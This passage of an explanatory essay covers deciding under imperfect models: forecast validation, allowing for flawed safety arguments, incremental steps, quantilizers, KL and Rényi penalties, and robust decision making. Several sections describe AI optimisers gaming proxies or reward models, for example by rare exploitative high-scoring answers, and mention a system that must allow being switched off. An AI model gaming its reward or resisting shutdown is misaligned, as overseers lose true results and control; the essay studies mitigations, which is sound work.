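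The results are theorems rather than experiments. They show how to check whether a model's success has carried over to new requirements, but not when to expect training to produce that success. The proposal is most promising where people can list many different things they want, as they can for driving, and weakest where nobody has imagined the important failures.

### When the outcome comes too late

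Every test described so far needs outcomes. In weather-like tasks, outcomes arrive constantly, so forecasters can work out how reliable their system is for each season, type of weather and number of days ahead, and where it stops being useful. Thompson and Smith point out that a weather model can produce a detailed forecast for this day next year, but nobody would try to use it.

Thompson and Smith have worked with a network of humanitarian charities that takes 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to spend it. For a heatwave in Pakistan in 2018, one of the two established that forecasters could be reasonably confident several days ahead, early enough for the charities to act. Thompson and Smith expect forecasts for some other hazards and regions to contain almost no useful information, and in those cases they would advise the charities to decide on other grounds.

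In climate-like tasks, people have to make decisions before they know the outcome. Modellers can still compare their simulations with the past, but Thompson and Smith note that such comparisons have limited power to show that a model is adequate, though they can easily show that it is inadequate. By Mayo's standard, a match with the past is weak evidence of adequacy because modellers knew about the past when they built the model, so even an inadequate model would have had a good chance of matching it.

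Experts then have to judge how far to trust the model, as they did for the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 2013. In the scenario with the highest emissions, the central 90% of model results for warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100 ran from 2.6 to 4.8°C. After allowing for other uncertainties and for different levels of confidence in the models, the panel called this range "likely". On the IPCC scale, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "likely" means at least 66%, so the two-in-three chance that Thompson and Smith cite is the minimum.

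On that reading, the chance that the real temperature falls outside the range is about 34% instead of 10%. If the experts' uncertainty followed a bell curve, a range with a 90% chance of containing the outcome would run from about 1.8 to 5.6°C. That would widen the models' range from 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, which is a large correction to make by judgement alone.

Experts can also narrow a range of projections. For its 2021 assessment, the IPCC combined the models' projections with observed warming and updated estimates of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. In a comparable high-emission scenario, it judged warming of 2.4 to 4.8°C above the 1995–2014 average "very likely", a narrower range than the newest models gave. Past warming had allowed a partial test of the models without waiting until the end of the century.

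The experts' ranges may never be fully tested, because each applies only if emissions follow a particular scenario. If emissions take a different course, even the temperatures of 2100 will not directly show whether the experts were right.

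## How should one decide with a model that is reliable only in part of its range?

People often have to act before any test has settled how far they can trust a model. They can still choose in a way that limits the damage if it is wrong. Five decision rules do this, at different prices:

| Rule | What it requires | What it offers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow for a flaw in the model | Rough probabilities of a flaw, and of harm if there is one | A more realistic estimate of risk | The estimate may depend mostly on guesses |
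| Move in small steps and measure again | Quick outcomes and reversible harm | A chance to stop soon after results get worse | Time, and a better option further away may stay hidden |
| Choose at random from the best ordinary options | Ordinary options that seldom do serious harm | A ceiling on expected harm | Exceptional options become unlikely |
| Penalise distance from familiar behaviour | A measure of distance that suits the model's errors | A limit on how far a search can go | Good departures pay the same penalty as bad ones |
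| Choose what does acceptably under many models | A set of models with at least one close to the truth | A tolerable result whichever model is right | Lower gains if the favourable models are right |

### Allowing for a flaw in the model

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument's being sound. Then

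P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The last term is then one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure.

Even if a more precise calculation from better data reduced the report's figure to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. A second argument would lower the total much more if it were independent of the first and equally reliable. Both would then be flawed only one time in a million, and the total would fall to about two in a billion. But if both arguments relied on an assumption that had a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the total could not fall below about one in ten million.

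Ord and colleagues base their estimate of how common flaws are partly on retractions. One statistical analysis estimated that medical journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 American physicists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because of lithium-7, which their model had left out, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

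Their main case is the particle collider. Before one opened at Brookhaven, New York, physicists calculated that the risk of it producing a form of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each step gives a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found one. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, which is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be here to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so this flaw turned out not to matter.

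A later safety study for the larger collider at CERN used several arguments, each of which still applied if the previous one failed. Ord and colleagues approved of this design but did not think it was enough. If society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the study has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument showing that it was.

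An article in Physics World calls such appeals to "unknown unknowns" a fallacy, because they treat a lack of evidence as a reason to act as if there were evidence. This criticism is unfair to the first guess, since people can count how often published arguments fail. It applies better to the second guess, because there is no record of how often disaster follows when a safety argument of this kind turns out to be wrong. The final estimate is almost proportional to that second guess.

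Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), on how the public should respond to warnings of AI disaster, replies that the probabilities people give for that disaster are far from tiny. It also argues that people have to work with rough probabilities whenever they can't avoid a choice, because doing nothing is one of the options.

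Ord and colleagues apply the method to their own paper too. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the estimate becomes

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still about a hundred times the report's figure.

The same calculation works for less dramatic choices, but it may do little to discourage risky ones. In the fertiliser example, the line predicts a yield of 96.7 at a dose of 12, and the true yield is −24. Suppose the farmer thinks that one of these figures is right but doesn't know which. A dose of 12 then has a higher expected yield than the safe 16 from a dose of 2 if the farmer gives the line more than about a 33% chance of being right. A farmer with serious doubts about the line could therefore still choose 12.

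### Moving in small steps

The farmer could avoid this gamble by raising the dose gradually. Starting from a dose of 2, which yields 16, and adding 1 each season, the farmer gets 21, 24 and 25. A dose of 6 then yields 24, so the farmer goes back to 5 and stops there. The gains of 5, 3 and 1 shrink by 2 each time, so a farmer who fitted a curve to the new results could have predicted the peak after two steps.

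Random variation makes the method less reliable, but mostly where stopping too early loses little yield. Suppose the weather adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 to each season's yield. There is then a 36% chance that a dose of 5 appears worse than 4, but stopping at 4 loses only 1 unit of yield. Stopping at 2 would lose 9 units, but the chance that a dose of 3 appears worse than 2 is only 4%.

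Small steps protect people only if the harm appears soon and they can undo it. A fleet that fishes slightly more each year may see its catches rise until the stock collapses, and fishing less afterwards may not bring the fish back. Small steps also lead only to the nearest peak, so if yields dipped and then rose to a higher one, the farmer would stop before the dip.

### Changing the proxy or stopping

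Small steps require the farmer to measure the true objective. Neth considers what people can do when they have only a proxy, and finds serious problems with every remedy.

One remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an optimiser can reach the best possible state if its proxy always includes the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity (the value added by a small increase, per unit of resources it requires) and everything else stays fixed. In their website example, revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total value of 18.8. If the designers first maximise revenue plus diversity while holding the other two fixed, revenue and diversity settle at 5 each and the total rises to 19.4. Maximising engagement plus well-being then brings those to 5 each, and the total to its maximum of 20.

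The designers avoided over-optimisation because each proxy included something to give up as well as something to gain. But they had to measure all four attributes, know how much each one mattered and keep two of them constant. As Neth points out, people who can do all this hardly need a proxy. The proof also depends on the condition that Neth criticised in the theorem about unlimited harm. Using several proxies has a similar weakness, since all of them may leave out the same thing.

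The other remedy is to optimise a proxy until the true result starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. This requires much less, because people need to know only whether things are getting better or worse. It does not guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, since the true result may fall from the start. Neth thinks this remedy is plausible for public policy, although laws or institutions may keep a policy going after people have noticed the harm. With an AI system, it also works only if the system lets people switch it off. Noticing the decline in time is still the harder problem.

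Neth also gives a way to decide whether a better measure is worth what one must give up to get it. The ideal proxy loss is the true value of the best possible state minus the true value of the state that maximises the proxy. In the example with happiness and beauty, the best state is worth 6.64 and maximising happiness alone leads to a state worth 4.25, so it is worth giving up to 2.39 in value to find and maximise the true objective instead. Someone who starts with 3 of each and can't give up that much should leave things alone, because their current state is worth 6 and maximising happiness would reduce that to 4.25.

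### Choosing at random from the best ordinary options

A search for the highest score can end at an option that people have never tried. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, presents a method by Jessica Taylor that avoids this. It gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, works as follows:

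1. Start from a collection of ordinary options, such as the trades that human investors make.
2. Rank them by the proxy.
3. Choose at random from the top fraction q, with common options more likely than rare ones.

If q is 10%, no option can become more than ten times as likely as it ordinarily is. Expected harm is therefore at most ten times its ordinary level, whatever is wrong with the proxy. In general,

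expected harm ≤ (1/q) × ordinary expected harm

This is the density-ratio bound on a model's error, with C equal to 1/q. Keeping the best of n random draws has a similar guarantee, because an option must be drawn to be kept, and it is at most n times as likely to be drawn in n draws as in one.

Consider again a scoring model that wrongly rates 1% of answers above all the others. Suppose that it scores the rest exactly right, that their true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each overrated answer is worth −10. The results of choosing from different fractions are:

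| Fraction q | Chance of an overrated answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | −0.10 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.59 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.62 |
| 5% | 20% | −0.28 |
| 2% | 50% | −3.67 |
| 1% | 100% | −10 |

The best fraction is about 20%, but if each overrated answer were worth −1, it would be about 7%. Someone who didn't know how bad the overrated answers were couldn't work out which fraction to use. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this criticism, describing q as a knob that people can turn for what seems like better performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also raises the question of where a trusted collection of ordinary options would come from.

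Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee depends on what the proxy leaves out. It holds if the omitted effects are only harmful, or if there is a limit to how beneficial they can be. Otherwise, great benefits may offset great harms in the average. Suppose half of the ordinary options have an omitted effect of +100 and the other half −100. The average is zero, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless. But if the proxy happens to favour the harmful half, choosing from the top 50% gives −100 every time. Carey proves that when the omitted effects could be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying ordinary behaviour has any guarantee.

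Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games, using recordings of people playing them. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the proxy measured how far it leaned. Systems trained to maximise the proxies got high proxy scores and low true scores in all three games, and the quantilizers beat them every time. Compared with plain imitation of the recordings, a quantilizer that imitated the top 1% did much better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the guarantee applied in theory. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated the rule that the theorem describes.

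*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a related guarantee for a system that explores every state of its environment and then settles in one chosen at random from those with high scores. The system does well if only a small fraction of states have wrong scores. Choosing at random helps because the wrongly scored states tend in practice to be the ones a maximiser would seek out. The paper notes that it would not help if those states were scattered at random.

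The rule protects less well against harmful plans when people apply it separately to each decision in a series. If they choose each of ten steps from the top 10% of options for that step, a harmful sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it ordinarily is. Ranking whole plans and choosing from the top 10% of those limits the factor to 10.

### Penalising distance from familiar behaviour

AI developers more often let a system search freely but subtract a penalty, usually the KL divergence, for departing from its original behaviour. The KL divergence is the average, over the new system's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. A rare answer therefore adds little to it, even if that answer's probability has risen enormously. If an answer that used to appear once in a million times now appears once in a thousand, it adds less than 0.01 to the divergence.

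Kwa and colleagues prove that this makes the penalty nearly useless when the score is heavy-tailed. A system can occasionally give an answer with an absurdly high score and otherwise behave as before. Suppose it gives an answer scoring about t in a fraction 10/t of cases, which raises its average score by about 10. The penalty depends on how likely the original system was to give an answer with a score above t. The table compares a heavy tail, where that probability is e^(−√t), with a light one, where it is e^(−t):

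| Score t | How often the new system gives such an answer | KL divergence, light tail | KL divergence, heavy tail | Rényi divergence of order 2, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 0.67 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.09 | 86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.01 | 977 |

With a light tail, raising the average score by 10 always incurs a penalty of about 10. With a heavy tail, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the answers become more extreme. In the last row, 99.999% of the system's behaviour is unchanged, so the true result may have hardly changed even though the score is much better.

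The proof shows that such behaviour exists, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think a system with a fixed penalty would more likely move far from its original behaviour, in which case the true result could still improve. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a set level. Once the average score is high, a system can raise it further by letting its ordinary answers get worse and making its rare, exploitative ones more extreme.

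The last column of the table uses a different penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, recommend Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order α above 1. For order 2,

Rényi divergence = ln(average of new probability / original probability)

where the average is again over the new system's answers. KL divergence takes the logarithm of each ratio and then averages. This one averages the ratios themselves first, so a single enormous ratio can dominate the result, and higher orders penalise large ratios even more.

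The two penalties also produce different optimal systems. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the best system multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If λ is 10, an answer scoring 110 gets about 22,000 times the boost of one scoring 10. With a Rényi limit of order 2, the multiplier is the amount by which the score exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 0, the answer scoring 110 gets only 11 times the boost of the one scoring 10.

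Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits how much the average score can rise. The score is only a proxy, so this doesn't establish that the true result improves.

A limit on divergence can also limit true harm, and here the choice of measure makes a large difference. Suppose the original system gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and the developers allow a divergence of 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. The new system can then give the harmful answer

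- up to 38% of the time under a KL limit;
- up to 1% of the time under a Rényi limit of order 2;
- up to 0.01% of the time under a Rényi limit of infinite order.

Under a limit of infinite order, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely, and a quantilizer with q at 1% gives the same guarantee. Penalties and quantilizers are therefore closely related, and developers can choose an order that falls between the two.

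Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by making a reward model's scores artificially heavy-tailed. They raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which keeps the order of the answers but exaggerates the extremes. They then trained a small language model on these scores and judged its answers with a stronger reward model. The stronger model's ratings rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but typically rose and then levelled off with Rényi penalties. The pattern was similar when the trained system searched for meaningless strings of text that the reward model scored highly.

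These results are encouraging, but the comparison favours the Rényi penalties because the researchers gave every penalty the same weight, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence for the same behaviour. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a stronger penalty rather than a better kind of penalty. The second judge was also a reward model rather than a person.

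The problem may also be rare in current practice, since the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. With one of them, outputting the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of responses would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. A heavy-tailed score would have allowed a much larger gain at a much smaller divergence.

### Doing acceptably under many models

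When people can't tell which of several models is right, they can look for an option that does well enough under all of them. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed a version of this approach called robust decision making. They simulate a plan under many possible conditions, find the conditions in which it fails and revise the plan to cope with them.

In the fertiliser example, exact measurements at doses of 0, 1 and 2 fit the curve 10x − x² + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) for every value of c. Suppose the farmer considers three values of c and whole doses from 2 to 5:

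| Dose | Yield if c = −0.5 | Yield if c = 0 | Yield if c = 0.5 | Lowest yield | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 39 |
| 3 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 18 | 31 |
| 4 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 12 | 19 |
| 5 | −5 | 25 | 55 | −5 | 23 |

A farmer who wants the highest guaranteed yield chooses 3. One who wants to minimise the largest possible regret chooses 4. Neither choice requires probabilities for the three curves. The true curve has c = 0, so the best dose is 5, but either choice is much better than the dose of 12 that the straight line recommended.

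The farmer had to choose which curves to consider. Adding c = −2 would lower the guaranteed yield to 9 at a dose of 3, so a farmer who wants the highest guaranteed yield would return to a dose of 2. The more pessimistic the curves, the less reason there is to leave the tested doses. Carey's theorem on copying ordinary behaviour is the extreme case, since it concerns what does best against every possible omitted effect. A set that is too narrow has the opposite problem, because all its models may share a mistake. Coste and colleagues applied the same rule to their ensembles when they judged each answer by the lowest of five scores, and the ensembles had this weakness too.

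### Why a little optimisation can help

According to Goldilocks' Law, some imperfect proxy helps if people optimise it by an intermediate amount. In the model that Marklund and colleagues used to prove this, the optimiser chooses a mixture P of policies that maximises

λ × (average proxy value) − (KL divergence of P from P₀)

where P₀ is an equal mixture of the policies that look best to someone with no information, and λ is the pressure to optimise. At zero pressure the optimiser simply uses P₀.

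The same formula shows what happens in a small invented case. Suppose a familiar way of choosing picks between three options with these probabilities:

- A, 50%: proxy 0, true value 0
- B, 49.9%: proxy 1, true value 1
- C, 0.1%: proxy 2, true value −10

The average true value then depends on the pressure as follows:

| Pressure λ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
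| 3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | −0.08 |
| 10 | −9.8 |

Light pressure mainly shifts choices from A to B, which is an improvement. Heavy pressure shifts them to C.

The formula also gives a simple test of whether a proxy will help. When the pressure is very low, the true value rises if it is positively correlated with the proxy across the options people ordinarily choose, and ordinary testing can measure that correlation. A good record on tested cases is therefore a sound reason to optimise a little, even when it does not justify going much further. It does not show where to stop, because a test of 1,000 ordinary choices would include C only about once.

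Marklund and colleagues note that holding a system back also limits the good it can do. They suggest updating the proxy while the system is in use. People could correct the system as they watch it act, and it could ask them about outcomes it is unsure of. People would then not have to describe everything of value in advance, but they would still have to recognise a bad outcome in time.

### The cost of caution

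Each of these rules can make people worse off if the model was better than they feared. In the light-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues analysed, for example, weakening the KL penalty improves the true result. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best system raises the average true value by 1/λ, so reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the gain from 1 to 10.

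Choosing from the best ordinary options gives up value in a similar way. Under the same assumptions, the average true value is 1.2 for the top 10%, 1.9 for the top 1% and 3.5 for the top one in a million. Choosing from the top 10% therefore gives up nearly two-thirds of the gain from choosing from the top one in a million.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors often depend on the true value. When they do, light tails alone guarantee much less. But caution also sacrificed substantial gains in some experiments, including Karwowski and colleagues' tests of a stopping rule and Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment.

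Caution gives up the most value when the true objective is itself heavy-tailed, because a few exceptional options then provide much of that value. A limit on how likely an option can become restricts rare excellent options as well as rare disastrous ones. Capping the score has a similar drawback. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading system, where real returns are heavy-tailed. If the developers capped its reward, the system would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

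People can avoid much of this loss when they can measure results quickly and reverse their choices. Over four seasons, a farmer who stays at a dose of 2 has a total regret of 36. The total is 6 for one who raises the dose by 1 each season, up to 6, and 76 for one who tries 12 in the first season and then drops to 2.
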